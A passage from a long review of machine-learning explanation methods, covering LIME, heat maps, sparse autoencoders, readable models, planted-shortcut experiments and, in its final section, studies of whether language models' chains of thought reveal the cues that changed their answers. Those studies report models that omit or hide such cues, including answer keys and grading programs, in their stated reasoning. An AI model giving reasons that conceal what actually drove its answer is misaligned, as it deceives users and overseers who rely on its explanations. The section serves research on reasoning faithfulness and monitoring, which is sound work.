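Zero and 0.5 are both correct, but they measure different things. Zero is how much the output would change if the snow melted under a pale sky, while 0.5 is the snow's Shapley value, or its share of the credit. Sharing out the credit loses information about how the features combine. Snow and a pale sky would also get 0.5 each in a classifier that requires both, and in one that adds half a point for each. On a photograph with snow and a dark sky, however, the original classifier outputs 1, the one that requires both outputs 0, and the one that adds half points outputs 0.5.

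### What patches cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues' example of the "retro" classifier, which responds to a sepia tint, shows a limit of every method whose explanations consist of patches. Suppose the classifier's output is the share of the picture that is sepia, and the picture has ten equal patches, all sepia. Each patch correctly gets a score of 0.1, but the explanation is then the whole photograph, without identifying the tint. Patches also can't identify other properties that don't belong to any one patch, such as overall sharpness or the animal's size compared with the trees. Nor can hiding patches reveal that an answer depended on the absence of something, such as a collar.

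*LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that the location of the most important patch in an image doesn't fully show whether a model has learned the correct features. If LIME highlights a wolf's head, for example, the classifier might be using the shape of the ears or just the grey colour. The user has to infer which feature it used, and may infer the wrong one.

### Methods that answer other questions

Gradient-based heat maps show which pixels an output is most sensitive to. A pixel's gradient is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software can calculate the gradients for all pixels at once by working backwards through the network, which is much quicker than testing a thousand altered copies. But gradients can miss effects that appear only with larger changes. Slightly darkening one pixel of snow would not change the snow-or-sky classifier's output, so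 the classifier's gradients are zero. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Garreau and Mardaoui found that, for smooth models, its totals for each patch are close to LIME's numbers. Heat maps show where the relevant pixels are but not how the network uses them. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) gives an example in which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" in the same photograph look essentially the same.

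Concept-based methods test whether a concept that a person has named affects a model's answers. Been Kim and colleagues published the best-known one, TCAV, in 2018. To test whether snow affects a network's output for "wolf", a researcher collects pictures with snow and random pictures, runs them all through the network, and records its activations, the numbers it computes internally for each picture. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups of activations, which gives a direction that stands for "more snow". The TCAV score is the share of wolf photographs for which a small step in that direction raises the output for "wolf". TCAV can test for a sepia tint, since the concept doesn't need to be in any particular place, but it can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for.

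Counterfactual explanations have a more practical use, such as showing what a rejected loan applicant would have had to change. In Rudin's example, the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. For the snow-or-sky classifier, the counterfactual is to remove both the snow and the pale sky, which shows that removing one is not enough. It is hard to decide which change is smallest. Rudin notes that the "minimal" change may differ between individuals, and paying off $1,000 may be easier for one applicant than for another. With photographs, the smallest change in pixels may be invisible, as in adversarial examples, so a useful method must be limited to changes that mean something to people.

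Other researchers study a network's internal parts to find out what it represents and how it calculates its answer. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to reproduce the original network's activations accurately by adding together a few items from a very long list. Researchers hope that each item corresponds to one feature of the original network, including features nobody thought to look for. Most of this work is on language models. Early results were encouraging, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites one study that used such features to find and remove bias in classifiers.

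Results from 2025 and 2026 are less favourable to sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that simpler methods did about as well, including at identifying misleading correlations in data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, at detecting harmful requests of a kind not seen in training. The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen. In the more realistic of their two settings, four kinds of sparse autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. On real language models,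 versions with partly random components scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Some of these components were not entirely random, because training could turn them by up to about 37 degrees from their starting direction. Even so, the result means that an item with a sensible label is weak evidence that the network uses that feature.

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results by arguing that sparse autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. If they are right, the method could suggest shortcuts a classifier might be using, which a person would then check another way, such as by altering inputs.

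### From single explanations to a whole model

To help people judge a whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues' method picks a small set of explained cases for them to inspect. It builds a table W with a row for each case and a column for each feature, where the entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute weight of feature j in the explanation of case i. For text, the overall importance of feature j is Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ), so a word that helps explain many messages gets a high score. The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of all the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. The method adds cases one at a time, each time choosing the one that increases coverage most, until it reaches a budget of B cases.

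For example, suppose the explanation of message A contains "Posting", "Host" and "Re", that of message B contains "Posting" and "Host", and that of message C contains only "church", and that every entry in the table is 1 or 0. "Posting" and "Host" each have an importance of √2, or about 1.41, while "Re" and "church" each have 1. If the program can pick two messages, it first picks A, whose words have a total importance of 3.83. It then picks C, even though B's words are more important, because A's explanation already contains both of B's words.

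This shortcut doesn't always find the best set, but the set it finds always has at least 63% of the maximum coverage. In one experiment, people with no training in machine learning read ten newsgroup messages with explanations per round and marked words that the classifier should not use. After three rounds, the retrained classifiers did better on the web pages when the program had picked the messages by coverage than when it had picked them at random. The selection could still miss a dangerous feature that matters in only a few cases, because such a feature adds little coverage.

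The step also needs features that can be compared between cases. The word "Posting" is the same feature in every message, but the twelfth patch of one photograph doesn't correspond to the twelfth patch of another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested comparing patches by properties such as colour, but left this to future work.

### Models built to be readable

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining opaque models and instead build readable ones, such as short lists of rules or points systems. She argues mainly that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, users can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%. A readable model avoids this problem because users can follow the calculation itself.

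This objection is strong against explanations that imitate the model, but weaker against a limited claim such as "greying out the snow in this photograph lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.15", which can be entirely true without describing the rest of the model.

Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS searched for a short list of rules for the same task and produced this one:

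- Predict arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18–20.
- Otherwise, predict arrest if the person is aged 21–23 and has two or three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Keeping COMPAS secret therefore did not make it more accurate there, but the example is limited evidence about complex models. As Rudin acknowledges, human experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and people could probably read it if the company published it.

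She has better evidence from credit scoring. In a 2018 competition, the organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation, but readable models predicted defaults just as well. She also argues that readability can improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Interpretable results helped her team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

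Rudin offers a general reason to expect this. When many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one of them is probably readable. The argument is plausible for tables of meaningful measurements such as age and income. It is much less clear that an accurate, readable model exists for photographs, since no short rule about individual pixels will identify a husky.

Comparisons of readable and opaque models on tables of data give mixed results. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises a study of 16 pharmaceutical tasks, which found that opaque models were slightly more accurate. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though the difference could matter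 a great deal in a hospital. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets, where 1 is perfect. The better of two traditional readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, scored 0.015 below the best opaque model on one dataset and 0.19 below it on another.

XNNTab, a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its features readable, came within 0.02 of the best opaque model on six of the seven datasets. It is as readable as a list of rules only if people can correctly name the features it has learned. Opaque models have also improved. In *TabArena* (2025), recent neural networks matched or outperformed boosted decision trees, which had long been hard to beat on tabular data.

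Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They compared the methods only with each other, so their results don't show how readable methods compare in accuracy with other methods. But they found no stable ranking for classification, and no dataset property they measured reliably predicted which method would do best. So finding that one readable method is inaccurate on a dataset doesn't show that the others would be too.

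For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a sparrow, such a network might match the bird's head, throat and feathers to stored examples and add up the similarities. Rudin says these networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they were adapted from. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she co-wrote, extends the claim to the hardest image benchmarks. The matches are part of the calculation that classifies the picture, which is an advantage over LIME. But an ordinary network still calculates the similarities, so a user who sees that two heads match doesn't know whether they match in shape or in colour.

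Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The accuracy gap varies widely across datasets, so a hospital or court could at least see what it gains by using a model it can't read.

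## Tests of whether explanations are true of the model

When LIME highlights three patches of a scan to explain why a network labelled it "tumour", the hospital has no correct answer to compare them with. It needed LIME because nobody there knew what the network's output depended on. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. Researchers have tried to get round it by testing explanation methods on classifiers they can read, by planting shortcuts, by proving theorems and by comparing methods with each other.

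### Classifiers with known features

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on two kinds of readable classifier, a logistic regression and a decision tree. They trained both on 1,600 book reviews, and separately on 1,600 DVD reviews, limiting each classifier to at most ten words for any one review. For each test review, they generated a LIME explanation of up to ten words and measured its recall, the share of the words used by the classifier that appeared in the explanation. Recall averaged over 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews.

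Recall ignores words that LIME lists by mistake. If a classifier used four words and LIME listed those four and six others, recall would be 100%. These classifiers also suit LIME unusually well, because their features are words, as are the units of LIME's explanations, and logistic regression adds up weighted words much as LIME's formula does. A deep network may combine thousands of pixels in ways that no sum of image patches can reproduce. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation of a model that is highly non-linear even close to the input.

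"Why Should I Trust You?" suggests telling the user how well LIME's formula matched the classifier's outputs on the altered copies. This would help with the snow-or-sky classifier, because LIME's best formula for it is wrong by 0.25 on all four copies. A close match shows only that the formula describes how the classifier responds to pictures with grey holes, which may differ from how it responds to ordinary pictures.

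In a second test, Ribeiro and colleagues included classifiers too complex for people to read, such as a forest of 1,000 decision trees. They declared a random 25% of the features untrustworthy, removed them from each review and recorded whether the classifier's prediction changed. A simulated user then used only the explanation to judge which predictions would change. LIME did better than the three alternatives for every classifier. But the simulated user knew which features to distrust, which real users often don't know.

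### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied users without that knowledge in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and tell dog breeds apart. In some training sets, they marked the pictures of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty might carry the tag.

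They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They took untagged pictures that a network had put in other classes, added the tag, and measured what share moved to the tagged class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% moved, and "normal" if fewer than 10% moved for every class and each of the three shortcuts. This test measured a network's dependence on the shortcut without using any explanation.

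Next they used four gradient-based methods to make heat maps of pictures with the tag, and compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The table gives the average similarity, where 1 means identical and two random images score well below 0.1.

| Method | Hands, bad network | Hands, good network | Dogs, bad network | Dogs, good network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
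| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag for the bad networks, but they also marked it for the good networks, whose answers the tag rarely changed, so the columns for the bad networks don't show on their own that the maps succeeded. For the dogs, the good and bad networks had nearly the same scores, and the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more clearly for the good one. A user who saw the tag marked on a photograph of a dog would have learned very little about whether the network relied on it.

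A user who doesn't suspect a tag may also look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore compared the maps of good and bad networks on such pictures, and concluded that none of the methods reliably revealed the problem. Their results are a little more favourable than that, because the two networks' maps did differ for three of the four methods, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, compared with 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation. But a user probably couldn't benefit from this difference, since someone with a single network has no good network to compare it with, and wouldn't suspect a hospital tag from an odd-looking map of an untagged hand.

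None of the four methods detected the blurred background, even when the experimenters knew to look for it. TCAV, which tests a concept that the user names, detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but it did not detect the blur either. If nobody tested the tag, TCAV's scores for the other concepts did not reveal it. A third kind of explanation, which ranks the training pictures by their influence on an answer, worked only if the user chose a picture containing the shortcut. Users who had not been warned of a shortcut did not conclusively reject the bad networks, whichever method they used.

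*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, says in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective" for unknown shortcuts. It proposes another way to score explanations on such shortcuts, which applies to every type of explanation. Even by Adebayo and colleagues' account, explanations can help to confirm a visible shortcut that the user already suspects. The husky experiment, in which the shortcut was snow, was close to this case.

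### Conspicuous features and informative ones

One reason for the false alarms may be that heat maps mark whatever stands out in a picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and explained their answers for the same test pictures with and without the watermark.

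The networks that could use the shortcut did. Their score (the chance of ranking a random dog picture above a random cat picture) was 0.92 on pictures with the same pattern of watermarks as in training, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the uninformative watermark scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

Clark and colleagues tried five attribution methods, but not LIME. The five included integrated gradients, which is related to SHAP, and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the neurons at each layer. For each map, the researchers divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole picture. This ratio was around 1 for pictures without the watermark and around 2 for pictures with it, regardless of which version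 of the dataset the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training explained 2–3%.

An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced similar maps. The researchers also reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks were about as accurate, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it. In a second experiment, on pictures of animals and vehicles, the shortcut was the brightness of the whole picture. Most methods gave brightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of what the network had learned.

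These results require care because a feature can affect an output without being informative. Suppose a watermark covers a dog's ear. A good network might use the visible part of the watermark to infer what the ear looks like underneath. Its output would then depend on the watermark, and a faithful explanation could include it, even though the watermark is not evidence of whether the animal is a dog. Clark and colleagues themselves use this point to criticize a popular test, in which researchers delete the parts of the input an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's performance drops. In this case the test rewards a method for marking the watermark, so a method can pass and still mislead someone looking for shortcuts.

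The networks that had never seen a watermark are an even less clear case. Their score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared equally on cats and dogs, and to 0.85 when they appeared mostly on dogs. Their outputs therefore depended somewhat on the watermark, so the high importance it received was not simply an error. The fairest comparison is between the networks that learned the shortcut and those that learned to cope with an uninformative watermark. The two groups' maps differed in the right direction, and the difference was statistically very clear across thousands of pictures, but it was far too small for someone looking at one map to notice.

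Clark and colleagues used one type of network and each method's default settings, and their shortcut was weaker than many planted ones. But the experiment weakens a common argument for heat maps. When a map highlights a watermark that turns out to be a shortcut, people credit the method with finding it, though the same map might have appeared if the watermark had been harmless.

### Finding and repairing shortcuts

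Looking at heat maps one by one is also slow. A method called SpRAy groups many of them by similarity, in the hope that each group represents a different way the network reaches its answers. Delzer and Bender tested it on networks with strong shortcuts and little data. In the hardest version of each artificial dataset, the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of 1,000 pictures, so it failed for only ten pictures in each class.

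In the simplest task, the network had to judge the brightness of a small red square but could use the brightness of the background instead. SpRAy sorted nearly every picture correctly by background. It did much worse on photographs of faces, where bold watermarks tended to appear on the smiling ones. Only 6 of the 30 pictures it picked out as unsmiling faces with a bold watermark fit that description. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's sex, SpRAy found no usable groups.

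SpRAy may have been right in some of these apparent failures. It often sorted the faces by background colour rather than sex, and it sorted some pictures of tissue by a black bar that covered part of the image. The bar happened to appear in only one class, so SpRAy may have found a real shortcut that the experimenters had not planted. The experimenters could not check because they had no labels for the bar or the background colour. They also had to tune many settings and draw most of the groups by hand, and they doubt whether someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have got the same results.

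Explanations were more useful for repair. The most successful method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters a picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the altered picture shows the other class. If it doesn't, the picture goes into the training set with its original label, which teaches the network to ignore whatever changed. The table shows accuracy before and after repair, averaged equally over the four combinations of class and shortcut. Group DRO, included for comparison, uses no explanations and gives the most weight in training to the combinations where the network does worst.

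| Task (and shortcut) | Before | Group DRO | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 61.3% | 94.5% |
| Smiling faces (watermark) | 51.3% | 56.3% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7% | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue (colour cast from the hospital) | 55.3% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

The counterfactual method came first in six of the nine settings that Delzer and Bender tried. In another version of the cancer task, accuracy on the worst combination fell with it from 42.1% to 36.2%. The comparison also favours the method in one respect, because it had a teacher and Group DRO didn't, though Group DRO did get the correct label of every picture's shortcut. The teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a second network trained on data without the shortcut. A hospital would need the time of a real expert, who might make mistakes.

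### How far a flag should move a judge

These experiments measure how often a method flags a shortcut in classifiers that rely on one, and how often it does so in classifiers that don't. Both rates matter to someone judging a classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of classifiers of a certain kind rely on a shortcut, and that a method flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 classifiers, it flags 240 of the 300 that rely on a shortcut and 70 of the 700 that don't. A flag therefore raises the chance of a shortcut from 30% to 77% (240 of 310), and the absence of a flag lowers it to 9% (60 of 690).

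A flag multiplies the odds of a shortcut by the rate at which the method flags bad classifiers divided by the rate at which it flags good ones. Here that is 80/10, or 8, so the odds rise from 3:7 to 24:7. If the method also flagged 80% of the good classifiers, it would flag 800 classifiers in total, of which 240 would be bad. The chance that a flagged classifier uses a shortcut would still be 30%, so the judge would learn nothing from the flag, however convincing the highlighted tag looked.

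Adebayo and colleagues' similarity scores are not rates, so they don't fit directly into this calculation. But where good and bad networks get nearly the same scores, as with the tagged dogs, the scores should hardly change a judge's mind. The rates also depend on which pictures the judge looks at. A method that reliably flags a tag in pictures that have it may never flag anything in pictures without it, so the lack of a flag in those pictures is no evidence that the network ignores the tag.

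LIME's recall of over 90% was measured on classifiers that people could already read, so it doesn't show how accurate explanations of opaque models are. This is a difficulty for the view that trust requires knowing the features, because an explanation method's answer about an opaque model may be wrong, and for most methods and models nobody has measured how likely that is.

### An impossibility theorem

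Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some popular methods and some questions, the two rates can be equal in the worst case. Their main result concerns questions about how a model f behaves close to an input x, such as whether slightly more snow would raise the output for "wolf". It rests on three assumptions:

- The attributions are complete, which means that they add up to the difference between the output for x and the average output for a set of reference inputs. In symbols, Σφⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], where φⱼ is the number for feature j and X is a random reference input.
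- The method is linear. In particular, if the model just adds up separate functions of single features, the number for each feature depends only on that feature's own function.
- The possible models are varied enough that a model's behaviour close to x puts almost no limit on its behaviour further away, where some of the reference inputs lie. Large neural networks meet this condition.

SHAP and integrated gradients are complete and linear, but ordinary LIME is not complete.

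Now take any rule for turning attributions into a yes-or-no answer to the question. Let its sensitivity be the lowest chance of "yes" among all the models for which "yes" is correct, and its specificity the lowest chance of "no" among those for which "no" is correct. The theorem says that

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin, without using the model at all, gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, which sum to 1. No rule based on these attributions can guarantee a higher sum.

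A model with a single feature, the share of a picture covered by snow, shows why. Suppose its output is 0.9 for a photograph that is half snow and averages 0.2 over the reference photographs. Completeness then requires an attribution of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Two models can both fit this description even if a slight increase in snow from a half raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other, as long as their outputs for other amounts of snow bring both averages to 0.2. A rule that uses only the attribution to decide whether the output rises must answer "yes" with the same probability, a, for both models. Its sensitivity is then at most a and its specificity at most 1 − a. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for each of them.

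The attribution of 0.7 correctly compares this photograph with the reference photographs, and the theorem doesn't contradict that. The mistake is to read it as a description of what a small change would do. Because the theorem covers every model in the class, including very strange ones, it doesn't establish how often attributions mislead about the networks people actually train. For a restricted class, such as models that are linear in their features, attributions can perfectly predict the effect of a small change. Anyone who can run the model can also find that effect without attributions, by adding a little snow to the photograph and looking at the output.

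### Agreement between methods

Without a known answer, it is natural to compare several methods and trust what they agree on. Schuster and Boge turn this idea into two criteria. The first, explanatory robustness, requires different methods with the same goal to give the same explanation for the same case. If z is an input together with the model's output, and A and B are two methods, then

d(A(z), φ(B(z))) < ε

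Here φ converts B's explanation into a form comparable with A's, for example by turning Shapley values into a heat map. The function d measures how far apart two explanations are, and ε is the largest difference the user will tolerate. The methods must also give different explanations for clearly different cases, because otherwise they could agree just by giving the same explanation every time.

The other criterion, explanation method robustness, applies to each method alone. If d′ measures how far apart two cases are, it requires that

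- if d′(z₁, z₂) is small, d(A(z₁), A(z₂)) is small
- if d′(z₁, z₂) is large, d(A(z₁), A(z₂)) is large

Two different cases can sometimes deserve the same explanation, so Schuster and Boge also allow a weaker version, in which different cases must only rarely share an explanation. They apply the same requirements to pairs of models, so similar models should get similar explanations and different models should get different ones.

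Clark and colleagues' experiment shows why agreement between methods isn't enough. All five methods marked the watermark, but so did the edge detector, and the methods also marked it for networks that had learned quite different things. A user who saw only the agreement might have taken it as strong confirmation. In the earlier calculation, each independent flag multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 8, so two would raise its chance from 30% to about 96%. If the second method flags a classifier exactly when the first does, because both respond to sharp edges, the chance stays at 77%.

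Popular methods often fail the criteria. Schuster and Boge cite work in which many heat maps looked strikingly similar for a trained network and an untrained one with random settings. In other work they cite, adding the same constant to every input changed the maps but not the predictions. In some studies, LIME and SHAP rarely agreed. Such failures are good evidence against an explanation, and stronger than the evidence that passing provides in its favor. Schuster and Boge say that nobody has yet established how closely passing the criteria correlates with being correct.

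It is also hard to say when two models are similar. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the models' outputs, though they acknowledge that this will sometimes be too crude. On the wolf and husky training photographs, a program that uses the snow and one that uses the animal give identical answers. If only those outputs count, the criterion requires similar explanations for the two programs, and a faithful method would fail it by reporting snow for one and the animal for the other.

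All of this assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the user, but people can also make explanations misleading on purpose.

### Changing the feature directly

In the planted-shortcut experiments, the researchers established which networks were bad by testing them directly, without an explanation method. Adebayo and colleagues added the tag and counted the changed answers. Clark and colleagues changed how often the watermark appeared on each animal and measured the drop in performance. Both tests work on an opaque model. The advantage of direct testing is clearest for the blurred background. Adding the blur changed the bad networks' answers more than 85% of the time, but the heat maps could not reliably reveal this shortcut.

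To test whether snow affects the program's answer, the northern shelter could cut the husky out of each of 100 photographs taken on grass and paste it onto snow. Cutting and pasting might itself change the answer, so the staff should also paste each husky onto a different patch of grass. Suppose the answer changes to "wolf" for 4 huskies on the new grass and 61 on the snow. The 4 changes roughly indicate the effect of the pasting, and the difference of 57 in 100 estimates the effect of replacing grass with snow.

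The staff still have to interpret this result carefully, because snow is brighter than grass and the program may be responding to brightness. They could test this with pale sand. They should also vary the sky, in case the program works like the snow-or-sky classifier. If a pasted husky looks unlike anything in the training data, the program may treat it differently from a real husky in snow. Testing the program on photographs of real huskies in snow would show whether it does.

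The main limit is that someone has to name the feature before they can change it. An explanation method can help by suggesting one, even if it is often wrong, because a wrong suggestion only leads to one more test. Suppose the 30% in the earlier example is the chance that the program relies on snow, and LIME flagging snow raises it to 77%. Suppose also that swapping backgrounds detects 95% of programs that rely on snow and gives a false alarm for 2% of the others (again, invented numbers). A positive result then raises the chance to over 99%, and a negative one lowers it to about 15%.

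## What language models say about their own reasons

Explanation methods such as LIME infer from the outside what an output depended on. People can ask a language model, a network trained to continue text, directly for its reasons. Companies now use these models to moderate posts, mark essays and sort medical notes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one of them. Given a developer's written policy and a post, the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then a decision.

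Suppose the northern shelter gives a language model the finder's description of each stray. One description mentions long legs, a grey coat and snow on the ground. The model answers "wolf" and gives the long legs as its reason. If that explanation is faithful, the staff have learned from one sentence which feature the model used. But a model trained on a lot of text about wolves could write the same sentence even if its answer depended on something else, such as the snow.

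A language model's description of its method can differ from the method it used, even in simple arithmetic. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe how researchers traced the internal calculations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model did some ordinary addition, but it also used something like a memorised table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its reply described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in schools, and left out the table. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, denies that such texts are really explanations.

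### Adding a cue to the question

Few researchers can trace a network's calculations like this, so most use a simpler test. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a particular answer, such as a note that a professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the cue presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the cue.

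In 2023, Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether the explanations GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 give for their answers reveal what influenced them. They arranged multiple-choice examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that the models often picked the option in that position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave reasons for the wrong answers.

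In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two newer models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The six kinds of cue they used, as listed in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), were an expert's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the answer before, a visual pattern, an answer key in the question's metadata, a grading program that accepted the answer, and a message that someone had obtained the answer without permission. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

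Young tried the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The cues changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These rates come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the cue. In a second count, any telling phrase, such as "the professor believes", qualified as an acknowledgment, and only the remaining cases went to a panel of judges.

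| Cue | Judge alone | Phrases first, then judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Automated grading system | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the relevant chains of thought mention the professor, but the judge found that only about half gave his opinion as a reason for the answer. Someone reading the others would know that the model had seen the opinion, but not that the opinion had determined its answer.

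DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, his judge applied a broader standard, and the model may have changed in the meantime. The gap is so large that neither figure is much use as a general measure of the model's honesty.

Users often see only the final answer, so they may not learn about the cue even when the chain of thought acknowledges it. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, and a reply that consists of a letter can't mention the cue.

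Whether a model's reasoning mentions a cue also depends on where the cue comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political views, and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to them. Every model recorded this less often when the information came from a tool, such as an e-mail search, than when the same text was in the user's message, and less often when it had to infer the preference from raw e-mails or notes than when a summary stated it. Both conditions apply to a moderation system that looks up a person's old posts before judging a new one, because it gets the posts through a tool and has to draw inferences from raw text.

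### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the cue test confuses leaving something out with misreporting, because no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They ran the test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that it classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful in every setting. They then replaced the written reasoning in those cases with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so in those cases the reasoning had affected the answer even though it didn't mention the cue.

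They also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor cue, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when the answer key was in the metadata or black squares marked an option. So some omissions seem to depend on what the model happens to include in a given answer, while others persist across attempts.

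Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, which requires a faithful account to include every critical cause of the answer, but not every step of the computation. This seems the right standard for someone deciding whether to trust a classifier. If the model labels an animal "wolf" mainly because of the snow, an account that mentions only the legs doesn't help the shelter, even if the legs played some part. If the model mentions a cause in only one of 16 attempts, that is also little help to someone who reads one explanation.

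### When the model has to write the steps down

A language model produces text piece by piece, using one pass through the network for each piece. Each pass can do only a limited amount of calculation. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text has to contain the steps that lead to the answer.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave models mathematics problems that were too hard for them, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer outright, and others took work to decipher. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for deciphering it.

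This is a relaxed standard. In METR's illustration, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The chain of thought passes because it includes the calculation, even though the dream is made up. The strict standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, and models did not do this reliably even when the clues were complex.

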